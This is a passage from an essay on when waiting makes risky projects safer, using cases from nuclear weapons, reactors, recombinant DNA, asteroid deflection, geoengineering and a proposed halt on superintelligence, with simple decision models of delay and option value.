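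The voluntary moratorium on tests that the nuclear powers began in 1958 had more worrying results. It lasted about three years, and the laboratories carried on with their calculations throughout. Retired designers remembered that people came to trust the computer programs more over time, especially after some senior staff had left. After tests resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a radioactive gas inside the weapons, would affect them as they aged. Without tests to correct the calculations, the designers' confidence had grown faster than their knowledge.

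The people who described this had reasons to stress the value of testing, since a permanent test ban threatened their profession and some of their statements came from a campaign against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi note this, and they also argue that a lost ability to build bombs would be easier to recover than it was to acquire. People would know that a bomb is possible, they could borrow skills from nuclear power and other work with explosives, and they might settle for a crude weapon that needs less judgement. The United States has carried out no nuclear explosive test since 1992, and its laboratories have kept certifying the weapons without one, so nobody has a direct measure of how much skill the designers have lost.

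Whether such a loss is bad depends on whether the project is desirable. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two writers for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, presented forgetting as something to hope for. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) likewise counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Because knowledge can be lost during a long wait, waiting can be a partial safeguard for people who would rather the project never happened, but a danger for those who intend to return to it.

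### Reactors that cost more with experience

Lockheed's troubles began when practice slowed down, but French builders of nuclear reactors had steady practice and their costs still rose. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, studied a programme that should have been ideal for learning: it had centralised decisions, highly standardised designs, stable regulation and fairly quick construction. Yet the construction cost per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation, was about 3.5 times as high for reactors completed after 1990 as for those dated to 1974. Grubler called this "negative learning". The increase did not extend to operating costs, which he found stayed remarkably flat even though operators had to vary the reactors' output to follow demand.

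Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that people had drawn general lessons from too few countries. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France and covered only 26 percent of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Because costs had risen in the United States and France but fallen in South Korea, they argued that rising costs were not inherent in the technology.

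Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticised the original paper for using data selectively and including misleading figures from early experimental and demonstration plants. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. This omission matters a great deal when construction is slow. Suppose two reactors each have an overnight cost of £5 billion, the builders spend the money evenly, and lenders charge 7 percent a year. A reactor that takes five years to build would cost about £6.0 billion with interest, and one that takes ten years about £7.2 billion.

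In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused learning curves with experience curves. A learning curve usually describes how a producer improves by repeating the same task. An experience curve describes how the cost of a whole technology changes as people build more of it, and that cost also depends on new designs, regulations and prices. Both sides were defending their own earlier work, and two of the 2016 study's authors worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The dispute over the size of the trend remains hard to settle, but the distinction between the two curves is useful whoever is right.

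Builders could have become better at each reactor design while costs rose because the industry kept moving on to harder ones. Rising costs therefore don't have to mean that people get worse at something the more they do it, which the Breakthrough Institute called an extraordinary claim in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Many economists who studied American reactors thought that experience had led the industry to design larger and more complicated ones, which took longer to build and needed closer supervision. In France, the economists Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque found signs of learning when they compared reactors of the same model.

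Cost is also a poor measure of readiness. When people learn about a reactor's dangers, regulators may demand changes that make it more expensive, as they did after Three Mile Island. Part of the rise in costs may therefore come from the kind of learning that Wildavsky hoped trial and error would produce.

The French record weakens the case for starting early in order to learn, because even long practice under good conditions did not bring the expected savings. But it doesn't show that waiting would have taught the builders more. South Korea's falling costs suggest that practice can lower costs, perhaps when builders repeat a design often enough, but a comparison of a few countries can't separate the effect of practice from differences in wages, regulation and accounting.

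### The pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to arrange research on the risks and called for an international meeting to review the pause and decide what to do next. The pause covered a small part of biology, and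 as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under graded containment, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. A low-risk experiment needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while a riskier one might need filtered air, sealed cabinets and a host organism too weak to live outside the laboratory. They still wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

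The weakened host did not exist yet, and Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama spent about a year developing one, a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients missing from the human gut and that bile would kill. In June 1976, NIH issued rules requiring that no more than one in 100 million such bacteria survive outside the laboratory. Curtiss's group did not have to run any of the postponed experiments to develop the strain, so preparation alone had made the later work safer.

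Researchers then tested the danger. In 1975 British scientists had volunteers swallow the ordinary laboratory strain and found that it disappeared from their bodies within about a week. Later in the decade a team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe did one of the experiments people had feared. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals, and everything the team produced was much less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with the standard laboratory strain needed no special containment.

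The polyoma result gives the practice argument some support, because it came from actually splicing the genes. But Martin and Rowe did this on a small scale, with protections that other people had prepared while the riskiest work was on hold. Strict rules slowed some research for years, but the main pause lasted only about seven months, so a rule of waiting that allows contained trials can end.

It is harder to say whether the pause prevented any harm. The experiments proved much less dangerous than people had feared, so there might have been no disaster even without it. Morone and Woodhouse had good reason to call this the easiest of their cases. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can organise a useful pause than that such a pause would have protected anyone from a catastrophe.

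### Asteroid deflection and DART

In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection*, a 1994 letter to *Nature*, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro feared a successful asteroid defence more than a failed one. Some scientists wanted to prepare ways of pushing an asteroid off course before it could hit the Earth, perhaps with nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro warned that anyone who could do this could also push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Many more asteroids pass near the planet than hit it, so someone misusing the technology would have far more asteroids to choose from than a defender would need to deflect.

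They compared the danger of misuse to that of a natural impact. An asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation had a chance of about one in 100,000 of striking in any year, or about one in 1,000 over a century. They thought misuse was more likely, given the history of the twentieth century. A defence that stopped 90 percent of such impacts would remove a risk of nine in a million a year, so building it would increase the total danger if the annual chance of a catastrophic misuse was higher than that.

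This comparison is less decisive than it looks because nobody knows the chance of misuse. Steering an asteroid into the Earth would take years and more precise control than nudging one away, and other countries might notice. A government that wanted to do terrible damage would have quicker weapons. But the project offers so little protection in an average year that even a tiny chance of misuse would make it do more harm than good on average. Their argument is strongest against keeping a powerful system ready before anyone has found an asteroid to use it on.

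Meanwhile, astronomers could look for the asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. None of those it found was on course to hit the Earth within the next century. The search greatly reduced the chance that a large asteroid would arrive unexpectedly, but it gave no one the power to move one.

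On 26 September 2022 NASA finally tried to deflect an asteroid. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, hit Dimorphos at about six kilometres a second. Dimorphos is around 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. The impact shortened its orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. It had chosen a pair of asteroids that posed no danger to the Earth, and no change the spacecraft could make to the smaller one's orbit would have made them dangerous.

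The test taught scientists how strongly the impact would push Dimorphos, which they could not have predicted reliably because their models allowed for a wide range of results. Rock flew off the asteroid when the spacecraft hit it, and the recoil added to the push. Dimorphos received roughly three and a half times the spacecraft's momentum, although the figure depends on the asteroid's density. A solid asteroid, or a much larger one, might respond differently, so the lesson from this one success only partly applies to other asteroids.

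After DART, it is hard to claim that every project must choose between full practice and none. NASA tested a method on a small, remote target without keeping a large nuclear system ready for use. Sagan and Ostro objected to building a dangerous capability too early, but not to learning about asteroids, so the test does not refute them. But it came 28 years after their warning, and anyone who thinks an undiscovered asteroid was the greater danger can fairly ask whether a small test should have come much sooner.

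### Solar geoengineering, where a small test may teach too little

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely studied version, aircraft would release material that forms tiny reflective droplets in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Volcanoes do something similar. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

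Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody could fully test the use of droplets to reflect sunlight without doing it at full scale. A small release could test how to produce the droplets. But in a full programme, aircraft would keep adding material to an existing cloud, where it would join onto older droplets and make them larger. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out of the air sooner. People would need to know how large the droplets become to know how much material to release, and they could learn this only by creating a cloud that would spread around the world.

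Robock and his colleagues also pointed out that natural variation in the weather would hide the effect of a small test on the climate. Suppose, using invented figures, that average world temperature naturally varies by about 0.1 degrees from year to year, and researchers compare years with the test to an equal number without it. If the test cools the world by 0.1 degrees, they need about eight years of each before the difference is twice its statistical error. If it cools the world by 0.02 degrees, they need about 200 years of each. A test strong enough for its effect to be measured in a reasonable time would therefore affect everyone, and Robock and his colleagues warned that it could disrupt food production for more than two billion people.

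Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues (2011) were less pessimistic. In *Can We Test Geoengineering?*, they argued that a test weaker than full deployment could reveal some of the climate's quicker responses, though it would still take many years and leave the slower ones uncertain. The Pinatubo eruption was a kind of natural experiment, but a single eruption can't show what happens when people add material every year. The trials that would be safe would not answer the main question.

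The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was too small to have a noticeable effect on the climate. A Harvard team planned to release up to two kilograms of material, such as powdered chalk, from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything, but it called off the flight after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and from environmental groups. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Opponents worried that small experiments would lead towards deployment and that people had not been properly consulted, concerns that apply even if a two-kilogram release is safe.

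Other groups have continued geoengineering research on different terms. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme of about £57 million on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. One would carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing any. In the same year Florida banned geoengineering, and Stardust, a private company that wants to sell geoengineering technology, raised $60 million. Countries in the UN biodiversity convention had asked for restraint in 2010, with an exception for small scientific studies. Governments still have not agreed on a standard for deciding whether the technology is ready or whether to abandon it.

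Of the six cases, this is the closest to what the practice argument describes, because people may be unable to learn how the climate would respond without a large, long trial. But the trial could do much of the harm they want to avoid. The cancelled balloon flight shows that people can also fail to learn things they could have learned safely.

### Comparing the cases

Four features help explain why these projects went differently: whether the damage from a failure was limited, whether a small trial was possible, whether preparation continued during the halt, and whether the halt had a set condition for ending. The table's entry for nuclear weapons describes the test moratorium that began in 1958.

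| Case | Bounded failures | Small trial | Preparation during the halt | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-1011 aircraft | Yes, for the loss of skill, which mainly wasted labour and money | Partly; 70 percent of experience carried over between versions | No halt; skill faded when output fell | Does not apply |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes for a failed test, but not for use in war | Yes for parts of a bomb, but not for the nuclear explosion | Yes, with too few checks on the calculations | None based on knowledge; it ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests |
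| Nuclear reactors | Yes for high costs, less so for a severe accident | Yes, but small plants said little about the cost of large ones | No halt | Does not apply |
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain at first, then limited by containment | Yes | Yes | Yes; a conference and new safety rules |
| Asteroid deflection | No for misuse, yes for the DART test | Yes | Yes; astronomers searched for dangerous asteroids | None formally agreed |
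| Solar geoengineering | No at full scale | Only for particles and equipment | Yes for models, with few outdoor trials | None agreed |

Recombinant DNA did well on all four features once containment was in place. Solar geoengineering does badly on most of them, and research on it has moved slowly. But recombinant DNA was also much less dangerous than people had feared, and its researchers were a small group who knew one another and wanted to get back to work. With only one such success in the table, nobody can tell how much the four features contributed and how much these other factors did.

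The nuclear test moratorium shows why the features should not be treated as a checklist. The laboratories kept preparing but ended up with misplaced confidence. Preparation seems to be much more useful when somebody can find out that it has gone wrong, as biologists and asteroid scientists could by comparing their ideas with something outside the computer, such as mice or the sky.

These six cases were chosen because they are well documented and each bears on a particular claim about delay. They are not a random sample, so it would be a mistake to count how many favour waiting. The evidence also ranges from hours of labour to the opinions of retired designers, which makes the cases hard to compare. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. France's experience shows that long practice does not always make a technology cheaper, and Asilomar shows that a halt can end.

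Past projects are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Completing six randomly chosen projects without a disaster would not rule out a 39 percent risk per project, because at that risk there would still be about a 5 percent chance of six successes in a row (0.61^6). The list also could never have included a project that killed everyone.

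## How "not yet" can turn into "never"

In the practice argument, the wait never ends because nobody gets any readier. But people can also wait forever when waiting makes the project a little safer every year. At each annual review they may reasonably decide to wait one more year, and if they always do, they never begin.

### A wine that always improves

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when someone should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the question. Whatever day the owner chooses, a later day would be better, so no day is best. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is the worst result.

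Suppose the wine's quality after t years is 100 × (1 − 1/(t + 1)) points. It reaches 50 points after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. Another century would add only half a point. There is still no best day, but an owner who opens the bottle in year 99 gives up less than one point by not waiting longer. The owner's mistake is insisting on the best date when many dates are good enough.

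The puzzle assumes that the owner has unlimited time and loses nothing by waiting. If the owner might die before drinking the wine, there can be a best date to open it, which depends on how fast the wine improves compared to the chance of dying. The patient who puts off heart surgery and anyone who has to deflect an asteroid before a known date of impact also have limited time. They may still choose the wrong time, but they can't reasonably wait forever.

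### A thousand small steps

Waiting can also go badly wrong when time is limited and every delay does some harm. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a device that gives him a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

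White (2017) notes that the pain at any one moment need not be very intense to ruin the man's life, because it will never stop. White calls the man's preferences intransitive because he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like him in one way or another.

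Suppose a committee reviews a new medical technology every year. One more year of safety work would reduce the risk of a disaster from 5.0 to 4.9 percent, and the benefits lost in a single year look small by comparison, so the committee waits. Nobody can explain why 4.9 percent should be acceptable if 5.0 percent was not, so the next review ends the same way. After fifty such reviews, two generations of patients have gone without the technology, though the committee might never have agreed to a fifty-year delay proposed at the start.

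The puzzle is equally a warning to people who want to begin. They could expand a risky project in steps so small that none adds a noticeable danger, and end up with a project that nobody would have approved as a whole. People fall into the trap, whether they are delaying or expanding, by judging each step only against the one before it.

Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next setting would look better when he got there. He argued that this is rational because a plan still binds if it correctly anticipated everything that happened later, including the change in preferences. The committee could likewise set a date and reopen the question only if it learned something it had not expected. The small benefit of another year would not justify reopening it, because that benefit already existed when the committee chose the date.

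Some philosophers reject part of the story instead. They argue that if 1,000 steps add up to agony, at least some of the steps must change how the man feels, even if he doesn't notice the change from one setting to the next. He could discover it by comparing his present setting with zero. Likewise, the committee could add up everything lost since the project was first ready for review, rather than only what it would lose in the coming year.

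A precise threshold also keeps "not yet" from turning into "never". Biologists could test a weakened strain against the survival limit in the recombinant DNA rules, and once it passed, they had no reason to spend another ten years making it slightly weaker.

### When to leave for another star

In interstellar travel, waiting clearly helps, and people can still calculate when to stop waiting. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considered travellers who expect ships to keep getting faster. If they leave now, a later ship may overtake them and settle their destination first. If everyone reasons this way, nobody leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap. Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, called the idea that newer ships will always pass older ones "incessant obsolescence" and complained that it discourages people from launching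 any mission.

Suppose the journey takes T0 years with today's ships, and the travel time falls continuously at a rate g a year. Travellers who wait t years before they leave will arrive after

A(t) = t + T0 × e^(−gt)

years. Waiting one more year postpones their departure by a year and shortens the journey by about g times its current length. They gain from the extra year only if the journey still takes more than 1/g years, so they should leave when it takes exactly that long. The best wait is therefore ln(g × T0)/g years. If the journey already takes less than 1/g years, they should leave at once.

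With T0 = 1,000 and g = 2 percent, they should leave when the journey takes 50 years, which happens after about 150 years.

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 368 | 418 |
| 100 | 135 | 235 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 18 | 218 |
| 250 | 7 | 257 |

Unlike the wine's owner, these travellers have a best date, because they measure success by when they arrive and every year of waiting counts against them. They don't need to find that date exactly. Compared with leaving on the best date, leaving 20 years too early or too late would delay their arrival by only about four years. Leaving now would delay it by 800 years, and so would waiting ten centuries to leave.

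Kennedy's own example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. The space blog Centauri Dreams reports that the journey would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second, and that Kennedy imagined speeds doubling every century. Travellers who waited 690 years could make the trip in about 100, for a total of 790. Under the formula, they would wait about 638 years and travel for 144, arriving eight years sooner.

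Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly ships will improve. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) criticised Kennedy for assuming that speeds would grow too slowly. Heller found that top speeds grew by 4.72 percent a year between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, while Kennedy had used 1.4 percent in one calculation. For a journey that takes 1,000 years today, the best wait would be about 83 years at Heller's rate and 189 at Kennedy's. At Heller's rate, nobody should wait if the trip would take less than about 22 years, so people should leave for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, as soon as they can travel at a fifth of the speed of light.

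Heller warned that such growth rates are hard to predict. A locomotive and a space probe have little in common, so a trend that connects them may be a poor guide to starships. Kennedy argued that leaving earlier may be better if growth changes, and that people should not delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. So the formula is more useful as a rule for when to stop waiting than as a forecast of the year to leave.

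### When ships improve only because people build them

The wait calculation assumes that ships will improve whether or not anyone builds them. A reader of Centauri Dreams disputed this with an example from computing. In 1982 he ran a year-long calculation on a $100,000 machine, and his cheap home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But if every customer had waited for a faster machine, nobody would have paid for the slow ones, and the fast ones would not have followed.

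Suppose ships improve by 2 percent a year while people build and fly them. If people don't, ships improve at a slower rate *a*, through progress elsewhere, such as better materials. People who build nothing while they wait should use *a* instead of *g* in the formula.

If a is 0.5 percent, they should wait about 322 years and travel for 200, arriving 522 years from now instead of 200. If a is 0.1 percent, then 1/a is 1,000 years, which is no shorter than the journey today, so they gain nothing by waiting. If ships improve only because people build them, a is zero, and each year of waiting delays the arrival by a year.

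This is the practice argument again, but it doesn't show that anyone should board the slow ship. People could send unmanned probes or fly to nearer targets, and postpone only the long voyage with passengers. They would then keep most of the 2 percent improvement while they waited. Whether this works depends on how well the lessons of short flights apply to long ones, since a short flight may not reveal what fails after fifty years in space. Each group of travellers may also prefer to let another group pay for the early ships. If they all wait for that reason, none of them gets better ships, even though waiting would make sense for any one group.

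### Proof that no project could give

People sometimes fail to become ready because they keep tightening their standard. Suppose a project has a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth of its value every year. If people will accept a 5 percent risk, they will be ready in just over 13 years. If they also lower the risk they will accept by 5 percent of its value each year, they will need about 26 years, and if they lower it by 10 percent a year, they will never be ready. A stricter standard may be justified if, for example, people discover that a failure would be worse than they had believed, but it is harder to justify if they adopt it only because the old one has come within reach.

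Other standards are impossible to meet from the start. To be 95 percent confident that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses, regulators would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A manufacturer can run that many trials, but nobody can do so for a project that humanity will attempt only once.

The futurist Herman Kahn objected to such demands in the 1970s, when many people wanted innovators to prove a technology was safe before selling it. In the Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, he argued that a complete study of a complex project is often impossible. He had never seen an advance study that justified going ahead with a project on the ground that people understood all its important effects. He thought such studies were worth doing, but that requiring full proof would just be "an expensive way of doing less".

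Kahn thought, for example, that a company might fail to get aspirin approved as a new drug, because even small amounts can cause stomach bleeding and scientists still knew little about how it worked. He also imagined an 1890 study that correctly predicted that cars would kill more than 50,000 Americans a year. He believed people would have banned the car, although most Americans later preferred those deaths to very low speed limits.

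He also thought that many people would rather be responsible for a larger harm caused by holding something back than for a smaller one caused by going ahead. This helps explain why waits drag on. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to face its victims, whereas nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved. Anonymous deaths can also make people too willing to go ahead. In the debate about nuclear tests in the Pacific, Kahn noticed that almost everyone involved accepted that each megaton of fission would probably cause about 1,000 cases of bone cancer or leukaemia worldwide, but many called the harm negligible because doctors might never detect the increase.

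His car example is weaker than it looks. An accurate forecast in 1890 could have led to a ban, but it could also have led to seat belts and safer roads decades earlier. Cars also killed people a few at a time, so the public could change the rules as it learned. Kahn himself compared killing a tenth of a percent of people in each of the next 1,000 generations with killing everyone in the next generation, and called only the second intolerable, because it would end history. So his case against demanding full proof applies well to aspirin, but much less well to a project that might kill everyone.

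Cars also illustrate a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In 1890 Americans could have designed their cities differently, but nobody knew why they should. By the 1970s they knew how many people cars killed, but millions of Americans could no longer get to work without a car.

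Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both sides. People who insist on full knowledge before they begin want it when it is hardest to get, while people who would begin and correct their mistakes later may find that they no longer can. Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. That is good advice where there is a choice of designs, but some projects have no version that anyone could easily undo.

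### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a very long wait. Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest that once humanity has reduced existential risk to an acceptable level, it should work out what is worth doing with the universe before starting an irreversible project such as settling other star systems. The forum entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes a description in which people might use improved mental abilities to help them decide.

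The people in this proposal would be waiting for moral knowledge, not safety. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill admits it may sound self-serving for a moral philosopher to call moral philosophy so important. He thinks it is that important if people are seriously uncertain about morality and can make at least some progress on it. If they can't make progress, a million years of reflection would give them no better reason to choose one future over another.

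This is the real proposal that most resembles Pollock's wine. If humanity were safe, it would have a huge amount of time, and each year of delay might lose very little. Suppose a year's delay loses one part in a billion of what people could eventually achieve. A million years would then lose only 0.1 percent, and even a small improvement in people's values would be worth that loss. But the same argument would apply at the end of the million years, and nobody has said how people would know that they had reflected enough.

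The economist Robin Hanson rejected the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that keeping everyone from acting for so long would require something like a world government with strong powers to prevent change. He feared that such a government would stop useful experiments and never agree to let people leave. Some readers who care more about the long-term future than Hanson does have also found the plan unrealistic, because people have never collectively held back from an opportunity for anything like that long.

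Supporters can reply that people would have to give up only irreversible projects. While the discussion continued, they could go on with science, art, business and ordinary politics, and test many ways of living on Earth. Supporters can also reply that the first groups to settle the galaxy might fix its values for everyone who came later, so going ahead would not leave the question open either. Part of the dispute is about what people want, since Hanson is less concerned than they are that the distant future should match present values.

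These replies make the wait more attractive, but they don't address Hanson's worry about how it would end. A government strong enough to stop anyone from launching a starship could also decide that the reflection was not over. Supporters would need to say who could overrule that government, and the arrangement would have to last longer than any constitution has so far.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

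Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported on a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until a broad consensus of scientists held that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

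In 2023 the institute wanted a pause of at least six months, but the new prohibition had no end date. Signatories disagreed about what this meant. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban and not a temporary pause. People who expect the conditions to be met soon and people who expect them never to be met could both sign the same text.

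Both conditions are vague. A consensus of 70 percent of researchers would be broad by some standards, but if the other 30 percent expected the project to kill everyone, few people would want to go ahead. The signatories also didn't say which experts would count, or whether the public meant the citizens of one country or of the whole world. Hardin reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. That is good evidence that Americans support a scientific condition, but it doesn't show whether those respondents would support the project once scientists had agreed.

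In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. They expect the halt might have to last decades, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

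Scher and colleagues are more specific about when the halt would end. Their possible conditions include a field of AI safety research with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. An inspector could check some of these. But they add that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability before lifting the halt. These are reasonable goals, but requiring them all could make the end of the halt depend on problems that people have failed to solve for centuries.

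Scher and colleagues could answer that a long halt is much better than extinction, and that leaders could shorten it if they later judged that less time was enough. But a permanent halt would forgo whatever benefits safe superintelligence could bring, so their answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose by never building superintelligence.

### How to make a wait end

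People can reduce the danger of endless delay by fixing the criteria before they start to wait, as Quinn advises. This makes it harder for supporters to lower the standard and for opponents to raise it. But people would then be choosing the criteria when they know least about the project. They could therefore allow changes, but only for reasons they did not know at the start, and require anyone who adds a condition to explain what evidence would satisfy it.

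Review dates force people to reconsider a decision, as the Asilomar meeting did. But a review can become one more occasion to postpone the decision, as it did for the imaginary committee. A review date also leaves the most important part of the decision open unless it comes with a default for when the reviewers can't agree. If a ban lapses unless they renew it, its opponents can end it just by blocking the vote, and if it continues unless they lift it, its supporters can keep it the same way.

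Somebody also has to judge whether the project has met the criteria. The National Institutes of Health did this for recombinant DNA, but no one has that role under the 2025 Statement, so each side could make its own claim about whether a consensus exists. A named judge settles the matter but may have the bias Kahn described, preferring the harm of a delay to blame for a disaster. A judge whose career depends on the project may have the opposite bias. Judges could partly correct for both biases by publishing their estimates of the harm from waiting and from going ahead together.

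A rule about the burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Let p be the chance of a disaster, D the harm it would do, and B the benefit people would lose by never starting. If starting can lead only to the disaster or the benefit, it is better on average when p × D is less than (1 − p) × B, which means p is below B/(B + D). That limit is 20 percent if a disaster would be four times as bad as losing the benefit, and 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad.

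When the harm is small and reversible, it makes sense to let a project go ahead unless opponents can show that it is too dangerous. When the harm could be enormous and permanent, the developers should have to show that p is below the limit, but they need a fair chance to do so. If regulators won't say what evidence would be enough, they have in effect imposed a permanent ban, and it would be more honest to defend it as one.

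### Waits that end too early

A wait may also end before anyone is ready, as the nuclear test moratorium did. A government may lose patience, or a company may run out of money and lobby for permission to begin.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that pressure of this kind will break a moratorium. The moratorium then has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. People who set stricter conditions for safety, which take longer to meet, may therefore make it less likely that the project ever meets them. A moderate standard that people keep to can protect them better than a strict one they abandon.

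Scher and colleagues recognise this danger in their own proposal. A government might suspect that another country was secretly building superintelligence, and leave the treaty to build its own first. The treaty might also become harder to enforce. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers could do with about 4 × 10^21 operations what had taken 10^24, and a training run that small would need no approval under the treaty's original limits. This trend is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as training.

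People who plan a long wait should therefore also plan for it to end early. They can start with the safety work that reduces the danger most, even if other work would be easier or more interesting, and finish protections one at a time instead of relying on a complete system that will be ready only in the final year. They can also agree in advance on the minimum precautions that would still apply if the moratorium collapsed.

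## Whether knowledge of the danger comes from waiting or from doing

People who plan to wait usually expect to know more by the end of the wait. Economists have studied this expectation since the 1970s. They advise people to be slow to do anything they can't undo if the knowledge will arrive anyway, but people learn nothing by waiting if they can get the knowledge only by starting.

### The value of keeping a decision open

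Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody could restore it afterwards. For example, people who leave a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but once they flood it they can't go back, even if they later learn that the valley was worth more than the electricity. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, called option value, because it lets people act on what they learn. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

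The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. People who replace every uncertain quantity with its average, and decide as if they will never learn more, take irreversible steps too often.

Suppose a project brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and people value a result next year at 90 percent of the same result today. If they have to decide now or never, they should go ahead when the chance of danger, p, is below 100/(100 + 500), or about 17 percent. But if waiting a year would tell them for certain whether the project is safe, the only loss from waiting is 10, from postponing a safe project. They should then go ahead at once only if (1 − p) × 10 is more than p × 500, which lowers the limit to about 2 percent. With a 10 percent chance of danger, going ahead at once is worth 40 on average,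 but waiting is worth 81, so they should wait.

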